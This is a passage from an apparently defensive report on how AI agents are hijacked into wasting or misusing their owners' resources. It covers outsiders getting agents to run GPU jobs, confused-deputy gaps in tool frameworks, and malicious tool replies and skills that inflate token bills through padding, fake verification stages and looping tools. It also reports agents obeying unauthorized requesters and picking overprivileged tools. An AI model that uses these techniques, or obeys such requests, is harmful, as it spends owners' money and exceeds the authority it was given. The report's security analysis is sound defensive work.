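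None of the seven categories in that sample is resource exhaustion, and the closest is service disruption, so the results are weak evidence about resource abuse itself. They are still useful for comparison. Gemini 3.5 Flash carried out none of the 50 planted instructions, yet it did what the attacker wanted in 70% of the ResourceHijackBench runs. The tasks and software also differed, but one likely reason for the gap is that a crude command in a stranger's comment looks more suspicious than an ordinary request in the user's own message.

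Splitting such small samples further by category leaves very few cases in each. Fifty cases across seven categories is about seven per category. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) set aside nine of AgentHazard's 376 resource-exhaustion cases for its final evaluation. With nine cases, one different outcome changes the rate by 11 percentage points, and six successes are compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 93%. With two cases, even two successes are compatible with a true rate as low as 16%.

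If one model complies in seven of nine attacks and another in four, their compliance rates are 78% and 44%, but two equally vulnerable models could differ by at least that much by chance nearly a quarter of the time. Reliably detecting a real difference of that size would require more than thirty cases per model.

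## Why does the abuse survive when data and credentials are out of reach?

The agents in ResourceHijackBench readily did an outsider's work but rarely handed over the resources themselves. When Zeng and colleagues changed the requests so that the attacker asked for a resource, such as an API key or control of a server, the attacker got it less than 8% of the time with each of the four models.

An owner can protect secrets in two ways. One is to let the agent read a secret but stop it from passing the secret on, through training, instructions or a filter on its replies. The other is to remove the agent's access to secrets and customer files. The experiment by Zeng and colleagues shows that resource abuse persists when the agent refuses to disclose secrets. The claim that it also persists when access is removed is inferred from how agents work and supported by some indirect evidence.

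### Asking for the key and asking for the work

Zeng and colleagues ran each case in two versions, with the same resource, attacker's goal, workflow, tools, simulated environment and model settings. In the direct acquisition version, the attacker asked for the resource or for the means to access or control it. In the hijacking version, the attacker asked the agent to use the resource on the attacker's behalf. With a GPU, for example, the attacker would ask for a login to the training server in the first version and ask the agent to run the training job in the second.

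The table gives the ASR in percent, first over all cases and then for condition resources (keys, access tokens and permissions).

| Model | Direct, all | Hijacking, all | Direct, condition | Hijacking, condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.4 | 84.1 | 0.7 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.6 | 89.6 | 0.0 | 94.7 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 7.6 | 70.0 | 1.3 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3.4 | 82.8 | 6.3 | 89.8 |

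In usable runs, GPT-5.5 never handed over a condition resource, but it used one for the attacker almost 95% of the time. For every model in every category, attacks that got the agent to use a resource succeeded at least 50 percentage points more often than direct requests for it. Direct requests succeeded most often in the knowledge category, at 12% to 21%. Without that category, their averages fall to between about 2% and 5%.

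This comparison is more informative than the hijacking rates alone. The agents withheld the key but ran the job. They presumably had no reliable information about who was asking in either version, so that can't explain the gap. They seem to have reacted to the kind of request, much as the agents in *Agents of Chaos* refused forgeries but ran errands.

Some of the direct requests may have failed because the environment was simulated. It held no real credentials, so an agent willing to hand over a key may have found none. Zeng and colleagues don't report how many of these failures were refusals. The distinction makes little difference to the owner, because in either case the attacker didn't get the key and usually got the work done anyway.

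The agents kept their tools for reading files and running commands in both versions, so the experiment did not test an agent that had lost its access to data.

### When there is no data to protect

Nobody appears to have tested this directly by measuring the abuse, removing the agent's tools for reading data, and measuring it again, so the argument has to start from how the agent's loop works. Even a refused request uses tokens, and the agent's computing time, quotas and outgoing messages don't depend on access to data. Removing the customer database would probably reduce the abuse of knowledge, and perhaps some other abuse that depends on internal information, but there is no obvious reason it would affect a training run on the outsider's own data.

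The nearest measurement comes from Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*. They used only a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) to turn general models into 21 single-purpose assistants, then asked them exam questions unrelated to their jobs. On average, three of the larger models, Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen-3 235B and Gemma-3 27B, failed to refuse 12% of the questions. When another model had rewritten the questions to look relevant to the assistant's job, the three models failed to refuse 83%. (The paper's introduction gives 70.72%, but according to its results table that is the increase in percentage points.) The much smaller Llama-3.1 8B failed to refuse about three quarters of the questions even when they had not been rewritten.

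These assistants had no company files to leak, but they still spent their operator's tokens on other people's questions. However, answering one exam question costs very little, and Lei and colleagues didn't compare the assistants with versions that could read data.

Developers have also used a real company's support bot in this way. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that Pepper, the restaurant chain Chipotle's bot, would answer complex coding questions and write Python code. One developer worked out how the chat window communicated with the bot, and another connected it to a coding program. They wanted free inference and did not need anything in Chipotle's records. Chipotle soon changed the bot to stop this. A law professor told Gizmodo that the activity did not meaningfully affect Chipotle's costs.

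A similar attack could have been expensive for Vercel, a company that hosts websites and has an AI assistant for its documentation. According to Vercel's *Protecting against token theft*, traffic to the assistant rose to about ten times its normal level on 12 April 2026, with a peak of 1,300 requests a minute. If traffic had stayed at that peak, the model calls would have cost over $10,000 a day, or about half a cent per request. Vercel sells the bot detection that it credits with stopping the attack, so it has a commercial interest in this account. Still, someone sent the assistant hundreds of thousands of requests in two days, even though it answers questions about published documentation and so gives access to little secret information.

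*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identified 513 open-source projects that repackage free inference from AI products as an interface for other programs. Of these projects, 93% began in 2026. Most of the products are general chat services and coding tools that offer free use under certain conditions, so the projects aren't cases of an agent acting against its owner. They do show that many people want model inference even without any data attached.

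### One request, five controls

Suppose a company lets its suppliers join the chat where its agent works, and the agent's job includes fine-tuning models on the company's GPU. A supplier's employee, who has no right to use the GPU, attaches a file of his own training examples and asks the agent to fine-tune a small public model on them and send him the result. The company has installed five common controls.

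The output filter scans the agent's replies for passwords, keys and personal data. This reply contains a note that the job has finished and a link to a model trained on the outsider's own examples, so the filter finds nothing to block.

The company also hides its credentials from the agent. A separate service holds the key to the training server and signs in when the agent calls the training tool. The outsider can't trick the agent into revealing a key it never sees. But the service signs in for every call the agent makes, including the one the outsider got it to make.

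The third control removes the agent's read access to the customer database and the company's private code, but the outsider's job needs neither. The only private data it involves is his own attachment, which he wants the agent to read.

A tool allowlist limits the agent to the tools it needs for its work. The training tool is on the list because the company's staff use it every week.

The sandbox isolates the training code from the rest of the company's machines, but it has to include the GPU, or nobody could train anything. If it also blocks outgoing connections, the outsider may not get his finished model, which is a real improvement. The training still uses hours of GPU time, though, and the agent can still type the test results into the chat. Blocking connections therefore doesn't stop an attacker who wants only results, like the one on Moltbook who asked for a model evaluation.

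All five controls work as designed, and some would stop a theft. But they have no information showing that this person has no right to use the GPU, and more controls of the same kind, such as a better filter for secrets, would not provide it.

### The confused deputy

The problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. The operators had given a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, permission to write files in a system directory so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

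In Hardy's account, the user didn't have to read the billing file or obtain anyone's password, because he only had to name the file and the compiler had the authority to write to it. The code that wrote the output had been correct until the operators granted the licence. After that, Hardy writes, the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from both the user and the operators, and no way to indicate which it was using for a particular file.

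Tymshare first added a way for programs to switch between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, an object that both identifies a resource and authorizes its use. With capabilities, the user would have had to give the compiler one for his output file, and he didn't have one for the billing file.

An agent in a group chat can take instructions from dozens of people. Its model receives requests, documents and earlier messages as one text, whereas the compiler received the user's file name separately. The resulting tool call names the tool and its settings but doesn't normally record whose words led to it.

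Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a formal version for agents. They write *R* for the set of permissions, where a pair (*a*, *b*) in *R* means that *a* may access or influence *b*. A confused deputy attack occurs when an authenticated user has the agent access a resource and

(user, resource) ∉ *R*, but (agent, resource) ∈ *R*.

The definition covers cases where the agent has a permission that the user lacks. In the paper's example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent can query the personnel database. The definition also applies when the agent has access to a GPU and the user does not.

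Their framework also shows why the training request is hard to catch. An action counts as secure only if it passes four checks. The first requires an acceptable objective that the agent's steps so far have served, and the second requires the current action to serve it too. The request passes both, because fine-tuning a model is an acceptable objective and the agent does that. It also passes the third check, on the source of the instruction, because the outsider is logged in to the chat under his own name. It fails only the fourth, which requires permission for each flow of information, because his training file goes to a GPU that he isn't allowed to use.

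Siu and colleagues describe the confused deputy as a failure of the third check, source authorization. But an authenticated user passes that check as they define it, so the permission graph has to stop the attack. It can't do so if the owner has recorded permissions for files and databases but not for GPUs, quotas and official accounts.

### Which tools, and which calls

Most developers who build an agent don't write the software for calling tools themselves; they use a framework. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined whether common frameworks supply the missing check. The paper distinguishes capability gating, which decides what tools an agent has, from per-call authorization, which decides whether a particular call is allowed, given its arguments and the person and session behind it. (A "capability" in this phrase is just a tool on the agent's menu.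 Hardy's capabilities came with authority over one particular resource.)

For a refund tool, capability gating determines whether the agent can issue refunds at all, while per-call authorization determines whether it may refund this amount to this customer now. A framework may also check that the amount is a number and the customer's identifier is text, but this check won't catch an attacker's account number, which has the same format as anyone else's.

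Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three products at fixed versions, looking for per-call authorization, a check that examines the actual values in a call and blocks it unless a policy allows it. LangChain and its companion LangGraph find the tool by name, usually validate the form of the arguments, and run it. LlamaIndex confirms that a tool of that name exists and passes on the arguments the model supplied. The Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe, restricts the kinds of action an agent can take, and the access key adds further limits. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards the amount, the customer and the other details as the model wrote them. All three products therefore have capability gating but lack per-call authorization by default.

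Mellafe Zuvic's demonstration on LangChain used a mock shop and a prewritten tool call that redirected the shop's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain executed the call, and so did LlamaIndex in a companion test. Because the call was written in advance, the demonstration doesn't measure how often a model would make one. A separate sandbox comparison gives some idea. When planted text presented an unauthorized action as part of the task, twelve cheaper models attempted it 60% of the time on average. Fifteen flagship models averaged 19%, though some attempted it much more often than that.

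The audit covers only the defaults in three products, and developers can add their own checks, including human approval. Stripe's remote service may also contain checks that the public code doesn't show. The audit reports no specific vulnerability, and it supports the case for ScopeGate, a tool that Mellafe Zuvic proposes to fill the gap. But anyone can check the code at the named versions, and none of the three frameworks authorizes each call by default.

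Payments are also a relatively easy case because the harm is often visible in the call's arguments. Checking against a list of approved accounts will catch a payout to a stranger. The training call from the outsider, however, might match a colleague's call in every setting, including model size and number of hours. To distinguish them, the check must use the requester's identity, which has to come from the harness because anyone can claim to be a colleague in a message.

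### When the account may do everything

Knowing who made the request would have stopped Hardy's user and the outsider in the chat, but it doesn't help in the situation Li (2026) describes in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*. The paper concerns high-performance computing, in which scientific researchers share large machines. They have started to use agents to check on jobs, repair failed ones and decide what to run next. Such an agent commonly works under the researcher's own account, with the same access to files and to the scheduler, the program that allocates computing time.

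In Li's example, a researcher asks an agent to find out why a job failed in project A. An attacker has planted instructions in the job's log, which the agent has to read. The agent follows them and reads files from project B or launches an unrelated job. Because the researcher belongs to both projects and may submit jobs for either, the system's records show only permitted activity by a legitimate user. Li calls this a hijacked authorized agent.

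In the terms used by Siu and colleagues, both the user and the agent have permission to use the resource, so comparing their permissions does not reveal the abuse. The agent has exceeded the limits of the task, and the computing centre usually has not recorded those limits.

The usual controls don't distinguish work the researcher requested from work prompted by a poisoned log. A login verifies the user's identity, file permissions determine what the account may open, and quotas and accounting records attribute computing time to the account. Even a complete record of the agent's actions doesn't show which ones followed from the researcher's request unless the software also recorded the task.

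Li plans to measure how often this happens with a benchmark called TaskBound. Each scenario will combine a user's task with a written policy on what the task permits, and fixed rules will determine whether the agent broke the policy. The scenarios will include scheduler commands, files belonging to a particular project, and silent changes to scientific settings. The benchmark will count completed tasks as well as successful attacks, so a defence can't score well just by stopping the agent from working. This follows AgentDojo, an existing benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security tests in settings such as email and banking.

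TaskBound is still under development, and Li reports no attack success rates, so the paper describes a plausible threat without showing how common it is. It also raises a difficulty for any solution based on the task, because scientific work is often exploratory. A researcher who asks why a job failed may not know in advance which files and test runs the answer will require, so a policy narrow enough to leave no room for an attacker would also block useful work.

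### Would least privilege remove the problem?

A security engineer might reply that all these agents have too much authority. The principle of least privilege holds that a program should have only the permissions its work requires. On this view, an owner who restricted GPUs, quotas and outgoing messages as strictly as data should leave agents nothing to abuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports the principle, recommending that owners limit an agent to the minimum it needs for its current task and context, and adjust that limit as the task changes.

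The objection is correct for tools that the task never needs. A support bot without a training tool can't train anyone's model, however a user words the request. An agent that summarizes documents doesn't need to send email, and removing that ability also protects the company's name.

Agents may hold many permissions they do not need. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested ways to remove them using requests from a fictional company with fifteen kinds of permission, weighted by risk. Limiting each agent to what its department might need removed 27.9% of the weighted permissions. Adding a small model that predicted which permissions each task required raised this to 84.4%, but the model also withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks. Noyan had decided beforehand that a deployable system must keep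 this error rate below 10% and have a precision of at least 0.90. None of the twelve published configurations of the two main models met both conditions.

The owner has to enforce the limit outside the agent, since agents don't reliably limit themselves. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, found that agents commonly chose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, especially after a temporary failure. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested eight models on the 544 scenarios from that work. Telling the agents how much privilege each tool carried reduced such choices by up to 19.3 percentage points. With an added instruction to use the least privilege, even the best configuration completed only 51.1% of scenarios without a risky tool, up from 18.8%.

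Abuse is harder to prevent when the task does need the resource, because the requester chooses the task. If an outsider asks for a training run, the minimum permissions for that task include the GPU. Noyan warns that an attacker can manipulate a task description so that the model grants too many permissions, but here the outsider can describe the job truthfully and even a perfect classifier would grant him the GPU.

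Dividing privilege more finely has the same weakness. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which to apply the principle: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step requires the chosen tool, what arguments the call contains, how much data comes back, and what authority passes to any sub-agent. The outsider's job needs the training tool at the training step, uses modest settings, returns no company data, and involves no sub-agent, so it passes at all five levels as long as the software treats his request as the task.

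An owner can fix this by defining the minimum permissions for each requester as well as each task. The outsider would then have no GPU permission while a colleague kept hers, and the attack in the chat would fail. This is a fair reading of least privilege, and under it the engineer is mostly right. But it amounts to per-call authorization, which requires verified identities and a record of who may use each resource, including the company's approvals and its official accounts, and removing access to data provides neither.

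Some abuse would remain even then. A colleague who may use the GPU for company work could ask for a personal model, and Li's researcher could be an authorized user with suitable tools whose agent has read the wrong log. A public support bot leaves even less to restrict. Chipotle's bot needed permission to generate text for anyone who opened the chat, and the developers took advantage of that text generation.

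## How can a tool's reply run up the bill without asking for anything forbidden?

The developers who used Chipotle's bot for free had to send it messages. In resource amplification, the agent's own users can send the messages, and the attacker only has to supply something the agent reads while working for them, often a tool's reply. That reply can be a page of search results with a note that there are more on the next page. It doesn't have to ask for a password, a private file or a prohibited action.

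### Why a reply keeps costing money

Each tool reply stays in the history, so the provider charges for it again on every later call. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the total charge.

Suppose the first call sends *P* tokens, made up of the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request, and every tool reply adds *T* tokens. The first call then has an input of *P*, the second *P* + *T*, the third *P* + 2*T*, and call number *N* has *P* + (*N* − 1)*T*. Adding these up gives *N* times *P*, plus *T* times the sum 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*N* − 1), which equals *N*(*N* − 1)/2. The cumulative input over *N* calls is therefore

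*N*·*P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 · *T*.

This leaves out the model's own messages, which also go into the history, so real totals are somewhat higher.

An agent that starts with a 2,000-token prompt and receives a 3,000-token tool reply after each of 20 model calls reads 610,000 input tokens in total, 305 times as many as in the first call. Reading the prompt on every call accounts for 20 × 2,000 = 40,000 of these, and reading all earlier replies on each call accounts for 190 × 3,000 = 570,000. The replies it read contain only 57,000 tokens, but it read each one ten times on average.

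The price depends heavily on the model. Zhang and colleagues use a listed rate of $0.15 per million input tokens for Mistral Small 4, so the 610,000 tokens cost about 9 cents. *Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026) reports costs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 that imply about $3 per million, and at that rate the same session costs $1.83. Neither figure includes output tokens.

Discounts for recently processed text can reduce this cost a good deal. Mistral lists such text at a tenth of its full rate, so if every repeated token qualified, the session would cost less than 2 cents instead of 9. But the discount doesn't always apply. When Zhang and colleagues ran 20 sessions with each provider, it cut the total by 50% at Mistral and by less than 1% at Groq, which hosts other developers' models.

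Halving the number of calls to 10 reduces the total to 155,000 tokens, about a quarter of the original. Halving the length of each reply instead reduces it to 325,000, a little over half. In a long session, an attacker therefore adds more tokens by doubling the number of calls than by doubling the length of each reply.

### Longer input, longer output, more turns

A session's bill is the sum, over all calls, of the input tokens times the input rate plus the output tokens times the output rate. An attacker can therefore raise it by making the input longer, making the model write more, or making the agent take more turns. Most attacks combine these methods, but each has a study that shows it well.

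Zhang and colleagues focus on input. In their example, a user asks for a report and the agent calls a document search tool that the owner has approved. The tool's reply is correctly formatted and on topic, but it contains a lot of useless text and a reason to look further. The harness stores the reply, and when the agent requests the next page, the model has to process the useless text again.

Output tokens cost more than input tokens, four times as much for Mistral Small 4 and about five times as much for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Output includes the model's reasoning, which Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) tried to prolong in *OTora*. They first steered agents to a web page they controlled, which contained a difficult problem and text encouraging long deliberation. The agent worked on the problem before returning to the user's task. Because the page stayed in the history, the agent also reasoned longer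 in later steps. With Llama-3.1-70B on an online shopping task, the delay rose from 30 to 325 seconds and the visible reasoning grew to 9.7 times its normal length.

Getting the agent to open the page was the less reliable part of the attack. It worked 89% to 95% of the time on two models whose internals Li and colleagues could inspect, but only 39% to 58% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could reach only through an API. Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo are several generations old, so the rates for current models may be higher or lower.

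In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) made agents take extra turns by registering 14 malicious tools alongside their ordinary ones. Some of these tools asked the agent to repeat a check, some sent it through a cycle of analysis, validation and refinement, and others suggested side tasks such as testing unusual cases. A conscientious programmer might do any of these things once, but the agents did them repeatedly because the last tool in a chain directed them back to the first.

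The effect was largest in Qwen-Code, a coding assistant that had 44 ordinary tools in this test. There, the model MiniMax-M2 normally used about 45,900 tokens per problem. With the malicious tools present, it used 6.5 million, or 142 times as many, and the average running time rose from 82 seconds to 38 minutes. The test used only seven programming problems, chosen because every model could solve them under normal conditions. The share of malicious tools was also high, at nearly a quarter. In a simpler agent with 100 ordinary tools, the highest increase was 14.6 times.

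Lee and colleagues also tried suppressing words that models tend to use to prolong their reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.2 still used 15 times its normal number of tokens on a set of competition mathematics problems. The technique shortens the reasoning at each step, which doesn't help much when the attack adds steps.

A tool's replies can keep an agent working even when they are true. In *OverServe*, Yu, Mamo and colleagues (2026) increased the number of API requests up to 94-fold with a tool that accurately reported unfinished work, although the attacker also wrote part of the user's request.

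Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, combined longer output with more turns. They altered the descriptions and replies of ordinary MCP tools so that the agent had to write a long stretch of filler at each of several numbered steps before the tool returned the real result. They used an automated search to improve the wording. Across six models and two benchmarks, the agents wrote an average of 57,000 to 90,000 tokens per query, compared with 87 to 1,298 with the unaltered tools.

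Mistral Large had the largest increase, 658-fold, from 87 tokens to 57,255. But 57,255 was also the fewest tokens any model wrote under attack. Seed-32B wrote 85,037 tokens on the other benchmark, but its increase was the smallest, 66-fold, because its output was already long without the attack.

These models ran on the researchers' own machines, so the loss was in computing capacity. The GPU memory that holds text in progress went from under 1% full to between 35% and 74%, and other work on the same hardware slowed to about half speed. An owner who hosts a model for several departments could therefore get complaints from people who have never used the affected agent.

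### What DoW-Bench measured

Zhang and colleagues built DoW-Bench, published in September 2026, to measure how much one approved but malicious tool can cost. It runs an agent with a tool that the researchers control and records the provider's token counts for each call. The main experiment had 243 runs on six model families, several of which were already old when the benchmark was published: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Large, Llama-3.3-70B, Nemotron-120B and Qwen-3-235B.

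The main measure is a session's cumulative input divided by the input of its first call, which was 305 in the worked example. The highest ratio was 14,293, for Mistral-Large under the simplest form of the attack. Harmless sessions also have ratios above one, because any agent that uses tools rereads its history. Their median ratios ranged from 1 to 55 across the six families, and one harmless GPT-4o session reached 209.

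Zhang and colleagues estimated cost by applying listed prices to the 78 of 256 runs for which they had prices. The table gives the cost per session.

| | Attack sessions (69) | Harmless sessions (9) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $0.715 | $0.014 |
| Mean | $0.820 | $0.014 |
| Highest | $3.404 | $0.025 |
| Sessions over $0.10 | 51 | 0 |

The attacks clearly cost more, but nine harmless sessions are a small basis for comparison. The prices also ignore discounts for repeated text, which would lower the attack figures. But the researchers capped turns and spending, so $3.40 is only the highest cost observed under those limits, and a longer session could cost more.

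Results varied greatly between runs. When the tool changed the form of its replies from turn to turn, the median ratio on Llama-3.3-70B was 1, so at least half of the eleven runs got no further than the first call. Another run reached a ratio of 2,436, so an owner can't rely on a model to stop early even if it usually does.

Zhang and colleagues found that the sessions with the highest ratios were mostly the longest. Across 24 combinations of model family and attack, the correlation between the average ratio and the average number of turns was 0.79. All nine runs of the simplest attack on Llama-3.3-70B ended within two turns and averaged a ratio of 23, while variants that built up more gradually averaged 386 and 117.

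A smaller comparison in the paper's appendix supports the same explanation. When attacked and harmless sessions all had exactly four turns and four tool calls, the attacked sessions cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as the harmless ones, depending on the provider and the form of attack. In the same paper, keeping old replies in full raised the cost by 21% to 36% compared with deleting or compressing them, which is relevant to limiting the damage. Both increases are far smaller than the 14,293-fold increase.

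### How a huge ratio can mean a small bill

A ratio can be large because the session was expensive or because its first call was cheap. Zhang and colleagues started each session with a request of only 2 to 10 tokens, which helped keep the first call short.

The ratio depends heavily on the length of the starting prompt. If the 20 calls in the worked example had started from a prompt of 40 tokens instead of 2,000, the cumulative input would have fallen slightly, to 570,800 tokens, but the ratio would have risen from 305 to 14,270, almost the same as the highest value in DoW-Bench. At $0.15 per million tokens, this session would have cost less than 9 cents.

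A session can also cost more and have a lower ratio. If the initial prompt is 20,000 tokens, as it might be for an agent with many tools, the same 20 calls add up to 970,000 tokens and cost more than either version above. The ratio is only 48.5, which is within the range of the median harmless sessions in DoW-Bench. An alarm set to go off at a ratio of 100 would miss the most expensive of the three sessions and flag the other two.

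For an owner, the more useful figure is the extra cost per session multiplied by the number of sessions. The median attacked session in DoW-Bench cost about 70 cents more than the average harmless one. If the attack affected every session, someone who runs ten a day would lose $7 a day, or about $210 a month, which the owner could mistake for heavy use. A company that runs 10,000 a day would lose $7,000 a day. These sums assume that the benchmark's prices and session lengths carry over to real use, and nobody has established that they do.

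This volume comes from agents that call the malicious tool during their normal work, so a popular tool reaches many owners with little extra effort. If a thousand owners each run ten affected sessions a day, they lose $7,000 a day in total, but each owner's daily bill rises by only $7.

A single session can also matter if the budget is small. For example, 51 of the 69 priced attacks would have exceeded a limit of 10 cents per task. A harness that enforces the limit prevents the overspending, but it may stop the user's task before it is finished. Whether an owner can avoid both overspending and unfinished tasks depends on how the spending limits are designed.

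### What changes in a working agent

Zhou and colleagues ran their attack in a simulator, with a single tool per query and prepared tool results. Dong and Lu tried a very similar one in a complete OpenClaw installation. They packaged it as a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent uses to do a new task. In the skill, they claimed that the data provider required a verification procedure. At each stage the agent had to supply a long list of numbers, and it received the requested data only after the last stage.

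The table shows the median results for ordinary requests and for the most demanding version of the attack.

| Model | Input tokens, ordinary | Input tokens, attacked | Ratio | Cost, ordinary | Cost, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.4 | $0.019 | $0.286 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.9 | $0.008 | $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.1 | $0.187 | $1.011 |

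With the milder versions included, input grew by a factor of 2.7 to 16.4. (Zhang and colleagues quote 6 to 7 times for Clawdrain, a figure from an earlier version of the work.) Again, the ratios are a poor guide to the bill, since Gemini had the highest ratio but the attacked Claude session cost more than three times as much.

The increases are much smaller than in the simulator, partly because OpenClaw agents can run code. Instead of writing out the long lists token by token, the agents wrote short scripts to produce them, which largely defeated the part of the attack that relied on long output. DeepSeek did this almost immediately, and Gemini did it after some attempts by hand. Writing out the full lists in the most demanding version would have taken well over 10,000 tokens, but Gemini's total output was only 1,273.

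Shorter lists did not stop the rest of the attack, because each stage still required another call. With every call, OpenClaw resent the history, its standing instructions and the descriptions of all installed skills. DeepSeek used roughly 150,000 input tokens whether the lists were short or long. Zhou and colleagues had measured the attack by its output, but in a working agent it mainly increased input, as expected from the formula.

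OpenClaw's large standing prompt also lowers the ratios, because they divide the attacked session's token use by that of an ordinary request, which already used more than 60,000 input tokens with Claude. The owner of such an agent normally has a high bill, and a fivefold increase in it can cost more than a hundredfold increase in a tiny one.

Dong and Lu calculated these costs at full list prices and describe them as upper bounds. Over 90% of the input in the attacked sessions was text the provider had recently processed. If such text were billed at a tenth of the normal rate, the attacked Claude session would cost about 21 cents instead of $1.01, and an ordinary one about 5 cents instead of 19. The attacked session would still cost more than four times as much as the ordinary one.

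This is the most realistic of the tests described here, but it covers only one harness, three models and a skill that somebody had to install. OpenClaw could also start such a skill on a schedule, without a user's request. Dong and Lu disabled that feature to protect their budget, so its effect remains unmeasured.

### What each ratio divides by

The published ratios look like scores on a common scale, but each study counts something different and compares it with something different.

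| Study | What it counts | What it divides by | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Input tokens over the whole session | Input tokens in that session's first call | 14,293 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens per query | Output tokens per query with an honest tool | 658 |
| Lee and colleagues | Input and output tokens per task | The same total without the malicious tools | 142 |
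| Dong and Lu | Input tokens over the whole session | Input tokens for an ordinary request | 16 |
| Li and colleagues | Visible reasoning tokens | Visible reasoning tokens without the attack | about 11 |

The same attacked session can produce very different multipliers under these definitions. The worked example used 610,000 input tokens, 305 times the input of its first call. If an honest tool would have finished the task in three calls with 500-token replies, the normal total would have been 7,500 tokens, and the attack would have multiplied the input by about 81. If the task needed 20 calls even with honest replies of 300 tokens, the normal total would have been 97,000 tokens, and the increase only about sixfold.

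An owner learns most from comparing an attacked run with an honest run of the same task, because the difference estimates what the attack added. Zhou and colleagues and Lee and colleagues come closest to this, but they tested settings that favoured the attack. Dong and Lu compare with typical requests. This suits their aim of measuring a working system, but it mixes the attack's effect with differences in how the agent does a job. A ratio to the first call needs no second run, so a harness can calculate it during a session, but it is a poor measure of harm unless the size of the first call is also known.

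### Why a correct answer hides the attack

Users usually judge an agent by its answer. In the attacks by Zhou and colleagues, the tool eventually returned the same result as the benign version, and between 76% and 96% of attacked queries ended with both a long chain of calls and a correct answer. With benign tools, the agents answered 84% to 100% of queries correctly. The attack therefore made some models less reliable, but a user who received the right answer had no reason to report a fault.

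Checking each step separately may not help much either. A request for the next page, another check or a status update is ordinary on its own, and the waste comes from the number of requests. Zhou and colleagues gave the full record of each run to two models trained to detect unsafe content, and these flagged less than 3% of the attacked runs. This is unsurprising, since the records contained hardly any harmful content.

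The agent can't easily notice the rising cost either. It chooses its next step from the task and the latest replies, and the harness doesn't normally show it what the session has cost so far or what the task is worth. Another search can therefore look like diligence. A person using the same tool might also click through to the second page of results, but would probably give up long before the twentieth because the search was taking up their own time.

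Completing the task correctly also helps keep the attack going, because a visible failure often ends a run early and so limits the tokens used. Partly for this reason, Li and colleagues required their attack to leave the task intact. In their tests, accuracy stayed close to normal while the work took about ten times as long.

Some attacks also prevent the agent from completing its task correctly. Lee and colleagues found that most models kept between 90% and 102% of their normal accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. But on a set of programming problems, three of the models fell below 10% accuracy because they ran out of budget or spoiled correct solutions by repeatedly revising them. Dong and Lu's most expensive Claude session also failed to return the requested data. A tool that interferes with a long chain of dependent steps is more likely to break the task than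 one that delays a single fact.

Delay is the other sign a user might notice. In one successful Gemini run, Dong and Lu's skill added nine model calls, six calls to its own script and 56 seconds. How much of this a user sees depends on the interface. A chat window may list every tool call, a terminal may show only a short progress message, and an overnight job shows nothing until someone reads the logs or the invoice. In the shopping task, a wait of more than five minutes would annoy someone at a screen but might go unnoticed in a scheduled job.

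### Why the attack needs no private data

Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls only what an approved remote tool returns. The attacker has no password, no access to the owner's files or internal network, and no control over the model or its provider. The user's task can be a weather query or a search of public documents. The agent sends the tool an ordinary request, and the tool returns text, as the owner installed it to do.

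Removing every secret from the agent's reach would therefore not stop this attack. Filtering outgoing messages for confidential information wouldn't stop it either, because the expensive traffic runs between the harness and the model provider and consists mostly of the attacker's own text. Checking the requester's identity wouldn't help, because the request comes from a legitimate user with a legitimate task.

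The attack requires that somebody install the attacker's tool or skill, that he take over one already in use, or that the agent open a page he controls. Lee and colleagues cite malicious MCP packages that have appeared on npm, a public software registry, as evidence that people do install such tools. They don't report that any of these packages was used to inflate a bill, and all the measurements in this section come from experiments that researchers ran on their own accounts or machines.

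The attacker's motive is less obvious than a thief's, since the wasted tokens are worth nothing to him. He might want to harm a competitor or exhaust a quota that other people depend on, and a tool provider that charges per call would earn money from the extra calls. A malicious tool can be more directly profitable if its replies get the agent to do useful work for somebody else.

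## Can a third-party tool put the agent to work for someone else?

A tool's reply can contain a task for the agent as well as padding. In *LeechHijack*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the group behind DoW-Bench) built MCP tools that work as advertised but sometimes also get the agent to answer a question for the tool's author. The tool's author doesn't need to take part in the conversation. The user makes an ordinary request, the agent calls a tool that the owner installed, and the tool's reply includes the author's task.

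### A calculator with a second job

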